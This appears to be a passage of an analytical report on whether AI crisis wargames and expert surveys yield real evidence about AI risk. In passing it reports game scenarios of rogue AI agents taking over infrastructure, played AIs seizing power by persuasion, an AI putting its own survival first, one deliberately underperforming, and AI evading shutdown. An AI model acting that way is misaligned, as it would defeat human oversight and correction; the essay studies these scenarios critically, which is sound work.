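The danger in the last row follows from arithmetic. If each system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 70 per cent when one team deploys, 49 per cent (0.7²) when two do, and 34 per cent (0.7³) when three do. Play shows only how often several teams reach deployment together, which the facilitators say was often. They also call it unacceptable for humanity's survival to depend on a roll of the dice, but they chose the dice themselves to represent uncertainty about safety.

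Readers of a short summary can't tell which findings were settled before play. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) listed the race between companies and the military attacks on the leader under the words "What they found". A second game with similar results adds little support if its designers built in similar assumptions. *AGI multi agent alignment simulation*, a forum post about a simulated AI race, reports many of the same patterns. One is that supply disruptions slow AI without stopping it, but the simulation has a supply disruption built in.

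Some other patterns probably reflect what the players already thought. The Chinese government and company teams tended to work as one team without being told to. Players also portrayed China as more consistent than the United States and at least as careful about safety. The facilitators say they have become more accepting of China winning an AI race, especially if an agreement protects Western states. But of the 35 games that weren't fully remote, 34 took place in Europe or the United States. The facilitators may mostly have learned how Western people interested in AI imagine China, which they could have found out from a questionnaire. They admit that a confident portrayal of a country isn't necessarily an accurate one.

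The best candidate for a finding that play added is that no team delayed its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns. The facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the option to delay in almost every game, and many players knew about those concerns and had spoken about safety in their roles as companies. If someone had asked them before the game, at least some would presumably have said they would delay.

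Nobody seems to have asked the players, and the rules may explain part of the result. Teams had victory conditions and often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, when they had nothing to gain by waiting. SIGNAL's players had a similar incentive to attack in the last round. Some players paused AI development before anyone had built the most advanced systems, and the facilitators say those games often went better.

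Two other patterns needed more than one team. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI, and the facilitators say their fear of such a war grew significantly. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or cooperate, at least one party usually cheated. The facilitator had secretly asked each party whether it would comply, which may have suggested cheating to some of them, but the parties still made the choice. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that international relations experts would expect many of their patterns. These two may be among them, since states have long worried about a rival's growing power and about broken treaties.

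The game is also meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. The Endgame, a game described in the post *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, is likewise meant both to teach the public how serious the problem is and to test possible outcomes. These aims conflict, because a designer who wants players to leave worried has a reason to choose rules that produce worrying endings, and those endings are then weak evidence that the worry is justified.

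### One committee and a script

RAND calls its AI exercises "Day After" games, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is often defined as AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario. Participants play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the American president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser.

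RAND writes both turns of its AI crisis game before play, so the committee's recommendations don't decide what happens next. In this report's terms, that makes it a tabletop exercise rather than a wargame. On the first turn, a cyberattack on robots, vehicles, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. On the second, a week later, the committee learns that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through the world's computer systems and taking over factories. Girven, a RAND researcher, describes the series of exercises as injecting "structured feedback" into a speculative field. The organisers get that feedback from the participants, who see very little of how their own recommendations would change the crisis.

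Smith and colleagues' first finding is that the government needs to identify an attacker quickly. The script withheld the attacker's identity, and the committee then had to say how to respond to the uncertainty, so almost any group would have wanted to identify the attacker. Two other RAND scenarios follow the same pattern, according to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026).

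| Scenario | What the script supplied | What participants asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency (4 runs) | A cyberattack by an unknown attacker | Rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure and a response plan |
| Two Moonshots (6 runs) | A Chinese plan to build AGI within 12 months, and an American company that claims to have built it | A better understanding of advanced AI at home and abroad |
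| Viral Uplift (10 runs, 119 participants) | A pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus | Above all, better biological surveillance and early warning |

In each scenario, participants wanted the capability that would have helped most with the crisis in front of them. The requests may all be sensible, but a government can't use them to decide which capability to pay for first, because the organisers chose the threats. Smith and colleagues suggest they may rerun Robot Insurgency with a committee that can identify the attacker quickly, which would be a good next step. If that committee makes much the same recommendations, attribution matters less than the first four groups thought.

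The Two Moonshots results largely fit the view that wargames elicit what players already believe. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's progress. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues don't report that anyone changed sides. A questionnaire about the two dangers, given before the first turn, might have predicted most of the recommendations.

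The organisers of Robot Insurgency also expected plans to be missing. One of their research questions was which "playbooks" participants thought somebody needed to write, and note-takers listened for answers. Joel Predd, a co-author of the report, had written a 2025 paper on the urgent need for AGI contingency plans. Others had noticed the gap too. One participant in an April 2025 exercise about a possible loss of control at an AI company remarked afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025).

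A single committee can still show confusion that its members wouldn't have reported in advance. In every Robot Insurgency run, participants wanted to shut down the riskiest machines but doubted that the government could do it. They also wanted to unplug vulnerable infrastructure but didn't know which parts were most at risk, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

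But a plan can seem to be missing when the person who knows about it isn't in the room. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts and 17 were current or former government officials. Smith and colleagues say they invited people from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. They don't mention Homeland Security, although some of the former officials may have worked there. Somebody could check by telephone whether a plan exists, as with Rubel's state emergency agency.

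All four groups recommended responses that required close coordination with companies and foreign governments, but only one pointed out that the rogue agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications networks needed for this. A careful reader of the script could have noticed the problem alone, but the other three groups, though experienced, apparently didn't, so running the exercise several times was worthwhile. In a Delphi panel, the organiser could have passed the point to the other participants and asked them to reconsider.

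The format can't show one side misreading another. Participants saw that a Chinese attack might call for a military mobilisation around Taiwan, while a rogue AI would call for rapid cooperation with China, and that the United States couldn't easily do both. Nobody played China, so the committee could only guess how it would interpret a mobilisation if it were innocent and under attack from the same AI. The Institute for Security and Technology assigned some participants to play China, but its account gives no example of a misreading.

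RAND Europe's exercises used the same format. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members. On the first turn, criminals were launching cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had government backing. On the second, a competing model with equal abilities and few safeguards was released with open weights, so anyone could download and run it.

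The officials struggled to act against a company their own state had funded. They found that they couldn't judge the model's risks without relying on its developer, and that an open-weight model was harder to control. All three difficulties were in the script, which the organisers had based on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which Shamir co-wrote, had already called for a European preparedness plan.

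The officials' wish for independent testing would have suited one of the organisers, since the UK AI Security Institute tests AI models for the British government. This makes the conclusion less surprising, but it isn't evidence that anybody steered the discussion. The officials also found international negotiations too slow for the crisis. They all played members of the national cabinet, so there was no ally in the room to refuse an agreement, and the finding presumably came from the script or their own experience.

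The most persuasive result is that the officials spent time debating whether they were in a national crisis instead of responding to it, because they had no agreed threshold for one. An official might have said in an interview that the thresholds were vague, but is less likely to have predicted how much this would delay a cabinet. An observer could also see the delay without relying on anybody's opinion.

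Results that go against the players' own interests are also harder to dismiss as what the players already believed. *AGI animals wargame*, a forum post, describes a September 2025 exercise in Warsaw with 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement. Mass mobilisation, one of the movement's standard tactics, struggled under political crackdowns, and great-power moves and food shortages repeatedly overrode the campaigners' efforts. The campaigners had little reason to want this result. But somebody had to order the crackdowns and decide whether they worked, so the reliability of the finding depends on those decisions.

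### Who plays the AI?

An AI crisis game includes a role that no participant has held or could hold, that of a machine with thousands of copies and uncertain goals. A retired ambassador can draw on years of dealing with governments, but no player has any experience of being such a machine.

Some games avoid the problem by having no AI player. The agents in Robot Insurgency never communicate, and their motives are unknown. Participants concluded that the government needed to understand the psychology of a rogue AI and how to talk to one. This was a reasonable response to the agents' silence, but RAND had chosen that silence when it designed the game. In Intelligence Rising, AI is mainly a technology that the teams build, and a safety roll determines whether it turns out well.

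In the AI Futures Project's game, a person plays the AI. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes Adler's turn in that role, in a room of about a dozen people. The other roles included a US president, a chief of staff and one person who represented everybody working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months. The AI's abilities grew at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, the project's own report, in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. Because that pace was set before play, no outcome of the game can be evidence that AI will advance that quickly.

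Dice chose the AI's values. Adler's roll produced a character that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. Using dice stops the player from simply acting out a favourite theory, but somebody still has to decide what each roll means. Suppose the organisers use one six-sided die, and the humans lose 90 per cent of games against an AI with bad values and 15 per cent of games with a good one. If four faces of the die give bad values, the share of games the humans lose is:

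(4/6 × 0.90) + (2/6 × 0.15) = 0.65

If only one face gives bad values, the share of disasters falls to about 28 per cent. The organisers' beliefs determine how many faces give bad values, so the overall share mostly reflects those beliefs. The separate figures of 90 and 15 per cent depend more on what happened in play, and organisers should report those.

Even these figures depend on what the AI can do. Adler points out that he is "not actually a superintelligence" and that a real one would probably make better plans. Schelling's theorem is a problem here even for defenders of games, because a human opponent can reveal a possibility that the other side has missed, but not one that only a much cleverer machine would think of. A human win may therefore mean only that the person playing the AI ran out of ideas.

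An AI win isn't a safe lower bound either, because the organisers may have given the AI abilities it will never have. In one of the project's games, the AIs took over largely by persuading people, and a participant afterwards doubted that real systems would be so persuasive. In that game, China's government was competent and very worried about AI, but it lacked the computing power and influence to make the United States accept a pause, and the AIs won easily. In an earlier game, the American government was the worried and competent one, and the humans won easily. The comparison suggests that it matters which country wants the pause, but each version was played only once, so the dice and the players could also explain the difference.

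The best examples of surprises are players' anecdotes about the game. In one, the AIs all had bad values but declined to build more powerful successors because they doubted they could control them. The idea is clever, but human players came up with it and could have written it in an essay. It shows that such a choice makes sense to a person pretending to be an AI.

In another game, the AI on the American side had good values but kept announcing that it was deliberately underperforming. The other players, who didn't know its values, took this as a sign of sabotage and were horrified. The AI's player explained afterwards that the AI had been trying to ensure a smooth transition. This misunderstanding is much like Arden's mistake about the naval escort, and it required two separate parties. The finding also doesn't depend on how well a person can imitate a superintelligence, because it is about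 how people might interpret an AI that refuses to work, and the players who misread the AI were more or less playing themselves.

A language model could play the AI instead of a person. But a model told to play a rogue superintelligence would probably draw on what people have written about rogue superintelligences, so its moves might reflect the views of many writers instead of one player. A model playing itself, with no instructions about its character, would provide better evidence about that model, though not about a more capable successor.

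### Do Green's results carry over?

Green found that students who acted out a conflict predicted its outcome better than experts who read about it. Much of an AI crisis game is also people bargaining with each other, so the advantage may carry over there. Most players partly understand from their own lives how company directors might argue about a risky product, or how ministers might disagree about who is in charge.

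The Panalba case is the closest match, since an AI company's leaders might also have to weigh profits against safety when deciding whether to release a system. Role-players predicted the Upjohn board's decision much better than novices who only read the case. If the same is true of AI companies, the refusal of every Intelligence Rising team to delay may predict what a company would do better than the players' own opinions. But Green's role-players had no victory conditions to meet. An organiser could test the idea by removing victory conditions from the game, adding turns after deployment, and asking everyone beforehand what they would do.

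There is no comparable support for the AI's own behaviour. Wright thought role-play works because it makes people notice relevant experience, and nobody has experience of being an AI. Green could also score his results against real decisions, but a game about a future superintelligence has no real decisions to be scored against. The same is partly true of the human roles in the later rounds, because no president has taken advice from a machine cleverer than the whole cabinet.

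### Comparing the games with real events

A few findings from these games can now be compared with real events. The Intelligence Rising facilitators reported that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted agreements on AI. President Trump's revocation of President Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office, in January 2025, fits that pattern. But anybody could have forecast it by reading the Republican platform of July 2024, which promised to repeal the order and came out in the same month that the facilitators' series of games ended.

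The European officials' concern about independent testing also proved relevant. Europe was excluded from access to Mythos, an advanced model from the American company Anthropic. In *Europe should blame itself for its Mythos exclusion*, CEPA, a think tank that studies European policy, argues that Europe has legal authority over such models but no trusted body comparable to Britain's institute that could evaluate them. This supports the officials' conclusion, but CEPA made the argument without a game and before Shamir and colleagues published theirs.

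Robot Insurgency's cyberattack, which RAND set in late 2025 or early 2026, did not happen, but it was a premise rather than a prediction. Intelligence Rising's list of teams has a more telling gap. The designers gave the company roles to large firms and chose Microsoft mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that small start-ups then led much of the innovation, while in the game start-ups appeared only as outside shocks. Playing the game 43 times couldn't correct this, because no player could act for a company that had no team.

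The designers were luckier with the speed of progress. In 2019 they made AI advance faster than they expected, partly to show players that change could come sooner than they thought and partly to keep the world's politics familiar throughout the game. By 2024 they judged that the faster pace was closer to the truth than their own estimates. So one of the most accurate things in the game was an assumption its designers had made without believing it, rather than something players discovered.

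## What follows when the players share views on AI risk?

Published accounts of AI crisis games contain more information about the players' jobs than about their opinions. RAND's players were mostly analysts and officials, and neither job shows how dangerous someone thinks AI is. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that people arrived at later games of Intelligence Rising knowing more about AI risk than earlier players had. This is slightly better evidence of their opinions. People can know the arguments without accepting them, but those who don't take the subject seriously probably seldom attend such games.

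The designers' background is easier to trace. They wrote the first structured version of Intelligence Rising in 2019, at a five-day workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that studied threats to human survival. Organisers who recruit through such circles will tend to get players who share their worries, while a company recruiting among its own engineers might well get players who don't. Even an open invitation may not bring in enough outsiders. Anyone with a web browser could play SIGNAL, the nuclear game, but Whetzel and colleagues report that strangers were so rarely online at the same time that the game's team took turns on "play duty", logging in when a visitor was waiting.

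The evidence that players of AI games think alike is therefore mostly circumstantial. There is much better evidence that experts as a whole don't.

### How far apart are the experts?

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 on threats to humanity. Its participants included AI specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the tournament's median estimates for AI. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports what a panel of AI experts thought in May and June 2026. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts.

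| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power | 5% |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

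The questions differ, so only the first two rows are strictly comparable. In those rows, specialists put the chance of extinction about eight times as high as superforecasters did.

People also dispute how surveys should ask about AI risk. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the 2023 survey because he thought its questions took the existential threat for granted. If many other sceptics refused for the same reason, the survey overstated researchers' concern. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's method.

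In mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked AI researchers a more open question, which was what one thing about AI worried them most (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). The response rate was only 7.6 per cent, and they analysed surveys from 4,260 people. Only 3 per cent named existential risk and 4 per cent alignment and control, while 11 per cent named malicious use and 9 per cent misinformation. They present this as a corrective to talk of catastrophe. But the two surveys don't contradict each other, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

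People who share one opinion about AI risk tend to share others. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their views formed two clusters. One group sees AI as a tool that its owners can control, and the other expects it to become an agent that they can't. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.3 for the statement that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, while academics averaged 2.9 and people in industry 2.7. For the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks, safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6.

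Only seven safety researchers seem to have answered this survey, judging by the averages Field gives for them, which are all multiples of one-seventh. Most of them came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. The figures are therefore weak evidence about safety researchers in general, but the sample illustrates the recruiting problem. An organiser who finds players through one fellowship may get people who agree about the off switch, the likelihood of catastrophe and much else.

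Recruiting widely would bring in more disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the variation in its panel's forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. We learn much less from these surveys about the government officials who might have to manage an AI crisis.

### Eight weeks of argument

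Players who share a mistake might be able to correct it by debating it. The Forecasting Research Institute tested something close to this in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. It found the concerned group through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and from the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

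The participants read background material, debated on a forum and held one-to-one video calls with members of the other camp every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Both camps estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

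| Median estimate | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even this small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each camp could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

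Despite their different headline figures, both camps put the chance that AI will outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 at about 90 per cent. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

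Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. A typical pair from opposite camps differed by 22.7 percentage points, and learning the answer would narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points on average.

The project had 22 participants, whom the organisers picked because they disagreed, so it can't show that discussion never changes minds. Adversarial collaborations in other fields seem to change minds somewhat more often. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 per cent of scholars who had taken part in one described some change in their beliefs, 24 per cent described none and 41 per cent gave complicated answers. These figures rely on recollection, though, so hindsight may have distorted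 them.

If weeks of debate with able opponents moved the concerned group by five points, an afternoon's game among people who agree is unlikely to correct a mistake they all make. A defender of games could reply that a game gives people an experience rather than another argument, and the sceptics did say that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them more than theory. But an AI takeover in a game shows only that the players and the rules could produce one.

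Later results don't show which camp an organiser should trust. By September 2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* found no correlation between participants' accuracy on those 38 questions and their views on existential risk. The superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate.

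Events may be more persuasive than debate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares 264 people's forecasts from summer 2025 with their forecasts nine months later. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are level 7 and the rise of humans is level 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap roughly halved. However, the question was about AI's importance, and people who agree on that can still disagree about its danger.

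### Forty players who count as two

A sponsor may find it impressive that 40 players agree. How impressive it should be depends on whether they would make the same mistakes.

Suppose each of n players estimates some quantity, and each estimate has an error with variance σ². Let ρ be the correlation between any two players' errors. The variance of the group's average is then:

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

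If the errors were independent, the average of m players would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent judgements:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of 40 players have a correlation of 0.5, the group is equivalent to about 2 independent players (40/20.5). Each player's error can be thought of as having two equally large parts, one shared by everybody and one unique to that player. Averaging gets rid of the unique parts, but the shared part stays however many people join.

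| Players | Effective number if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 40 | 8.2 | 2.0 |
| 400 | 400 | 9.8 | 2.0 |

The last row shows the effect of repeating a 40-player game ten times within one community. If a single player's estimate is typically wrong by 10 percentage points, the average of 40 such estimates is typically wrong by 7.2, and the average of 400 by 7.1. Repetition does very little to correct a mistake that everyone shares, though it does show how much of a result came from dice or from one loud player.

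Recruiting from a second community helps more. If 20 players come from each of two groups, and the groups' errors are unrelated, the effective number rises from 2.0 to 3.8 with no extra players. That assumption is optimistic, because both camps in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress. On four AI benchmarks, the specialists had given an average probability of 24.6 per cent to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. But the Forecasting Research Institute also found that, across all the resolved questions, the median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, so the forecasters' errors can't all have been the same.

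Nobody can measure ρ for a question such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe, because measuring people's errors requires knowing the answer. The correlation between their opinions is a poor substitute, since people may agree because they are right. The formula also applies only to estimates, not to lists of ideas, where one unusual player is enough to add an idea the others missed. It is most useful as a warning against treating the number of players as a measure of how much evidence they provide.

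### Counting one belief twice

A community can also mistake its own opinion for new evidence. Some members design a game around a danger they believe in, and other members play it. The danger appears in the game, and the community then cites the report on the game as a reason to believe in the danger.

How much a game's result should change anyone's mind depends on how much more likely that result is if the danger is real than if it isn't. Suppose a worried group thinks there is a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that an AI company will lose control of a system within ten years. Its game ends in a loss of control, and the group treats that ending as three times as likely if the danger is real. It therefore triples its odds to 3 to 4, or 43 per cent. After a second game with the same ending, it triples them again to 9 to 4, or 69 per cent. But if these players and rules would have produced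 that ending nine times out of ten whether or not the danger is real, the correct multiplier is 0.9/0.9, or 1, and the estimate should have stayed at 20 per cent.

The same mistake can also lower an estimate. Suppose a company's engineers think the chance of a dangerous world is 1 per cent, and they write rules under which an off switch always works. They play two games, and both end when somebody presses the switch. If they treat each ending as a third as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, their estimate falls to about 0.1 per cent, although they have learned only that players will use a switch when the rules guarantee it works.

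The error can also spread when people defer to peers they respect. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for each camp was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Following peers is sensible if they have seen new evidence, but if they were reacting to a game, anyone who follows them counts the game as evidence again, perhaps without having heard of it.

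A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent and finds a crux with a 20 per cent chance of being resolved in a way that would lower their estimate to 6.2 per cent. The other answer would raise it to 29.7 per cent. The weighted average is 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7, which equals the original 25 per cent.

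Organisers who are confident that a game will leave them more worried, whatever the players do, already have their reasons for worrying and should adjust their estimate of the risk now. They may reasonably expect newcomers to leave more worried, as Intelligence Rising's designers hoped, or more reassured, as a company might hope. Such a change would show that the game had taught newcomers the organisers' view, but it wouldn't be evidence that the view was right.

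### What people who agree can still find out

Players who share views on AI risk can still discover that their plans conflict. Suppose Arden's ministry invites officials who all think a rogue AI would be a grave danger, and tells them that one is running in a data centre. They all want to stop it. The interior ministry orders the power cut, but the cyber agency has just told the operator to keep every machine running so that the agency can copy the evidence. The health ministry learns that two hospitals keep their records in the same building and promises them that the power will stay on.

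This finding doesn't depend on whether a rogue AI is likely, because the plans would also conflict in a fire or an ordinary cyberattack. The 40 officials' errors about AI risk may be highly correlated, but their knowledge of their own departments' procedures is not. They may therefore amount to two independent sources on AI risk and nearly 40 on those procedures.

An analyst could find the collision by reading the plans side by side, but 40 plans make 780 possible pairs, and the analyst would have to guess which pairs matter. A game's events narrow the search. Unclear authority is easier to find without a game, because the ministry could ask each official separately who has the power to shut down a data centre and compare the answers.

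Games with like-minded players are worse at revealing how disagreement would delay a government. A real cabinet would probably include somebody who doubted that the AI was dangerous, and might spend the first day arguing about it. Players who already agree that it is dangerous skip that argument, so the ministry would overestimate how fast a government can act. Players who all doubted the danger might instead never reach the stage at which the plans conflict.

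### Testing what a game adds

An organiser who wants to know whether a game added anything should begin with the written forecasts and open lists described earlier. For an AI game, the organiser should also use the form to ask participants how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. The answers could show how similar the players' views are, ideally early enough to invite somebody else.

To learn which findings depend on players' views about AI risk, the ministry could run one game with worried players, one with sceptics and one with both. If all three groups discover that nobody can lawfully shut down the data centre, that finding probably has little to do with their views. Changing only the players isn't enough, because the scenario and rules also reflect their writers' beliefs. The two camps could first agree which results would support which view, and then each write a version of the game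 for the other to play.

Researchers have long wanted games they could rerun. Niblack and Kanter (1990), in *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, describe a RAND crisis game with a system for recording play and a design that let them change key variables and play again. Experimental wargaming, the approach behind SIGNAL, turns this into a nine-step procedure. Researchers have to decide what they will vary and measure before they build a prototype. They also estimate how many games they need. SIGNAL's designers needed so many games that they put it online.

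David Banks, who directs the King's Wargaming Network in London, thinks this model leaves out most wargames, which have looser rules and few repetitions. He suggests in *Admitting what we know & knowing what that means* that games can serve other kinds of study, with different requirements.

| Purpose | Scenario | Whose expertise matters most | Rules | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a single case | Prominent | Players and adjudicators | Loose or semi-rigid | A narrative |
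| Trace how causes produce an outcome | High on the factors expected to matter | Adjudicators | Semi-rigid | Conditions, stages and impact |
| Organise facts into a framework | Illuminating | Players and adjudicators | Loose | Factors and where they meet or conflict |
| Evaluate strategies | Typical | Designers | Rigid | Decisions and outcomes |

These are proposals, not test results, but they help with like-minded groups because they indicate whose beliefs need the most variety. In a game about how an AI crisis might spread, a mixed set of players won't help much if the adjudicators all share the same views on AI risk. His wider research programme would study five features of wargames one at a time to see whether each produces sound knowledge: the way they represent the world, players' consequential decisions, adjudication, immersion and custom design. The ministry could study the role of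 players' decisions by giving a comparison group the same briefing but no power to change what happens next.

To compare a wargame with other methods, the ministry could randomly divide 36 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, into three groups of 12. All get the same briefing. One group discusses it, one answers as a Delphi panel, and one plays a wargame. An editor then rewrites all the findings in the same plain style, removes any mention of moves or teams, and shuffles the findings. Two coders, one from each camp, check each finding against the lists that participants wrote before the briefing. The coders don't know which group produced it, so they can't favour the method they prefer. Other staff check what they can against laws, contracts and emergency plans. The numbers below are invented.

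| | Discussion | Delphi panel | Wargame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | 30 | 28 | 40 |
| Already on somebody's list | 21 | 17 | 28 |
| New | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| New and confirmed | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Confirmed, and found by no other group | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Cost | £12,000 | £16,000 | £90,000 |
| Cost per new, confirmed finding | £2,000 | £2,000 | £10,000 |

The wargame produced the longest report, but 28 of its 40 findings were already on somebody's list that morning. Each new, confirmed finding cost five times as much as one from the panel, and the difference between nine such findings and eight could easily be luck. Claims about how a future AI would behave can't yet be counted as confirmed.

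The case for the game is that it produced five findings that neither of the other groups did, at £18,000 each. If one of them is the planned power cut that would shut off the hospitals' records, £90,000 may be cheap. But a second Delphi panel would also find things the first missed. Five panels would cost £80,000 and, if each made half as many new, confirmed findings as the one before, would make about 15 in total. The ministry could pay for a second panel first and see whether it finds the power cut.
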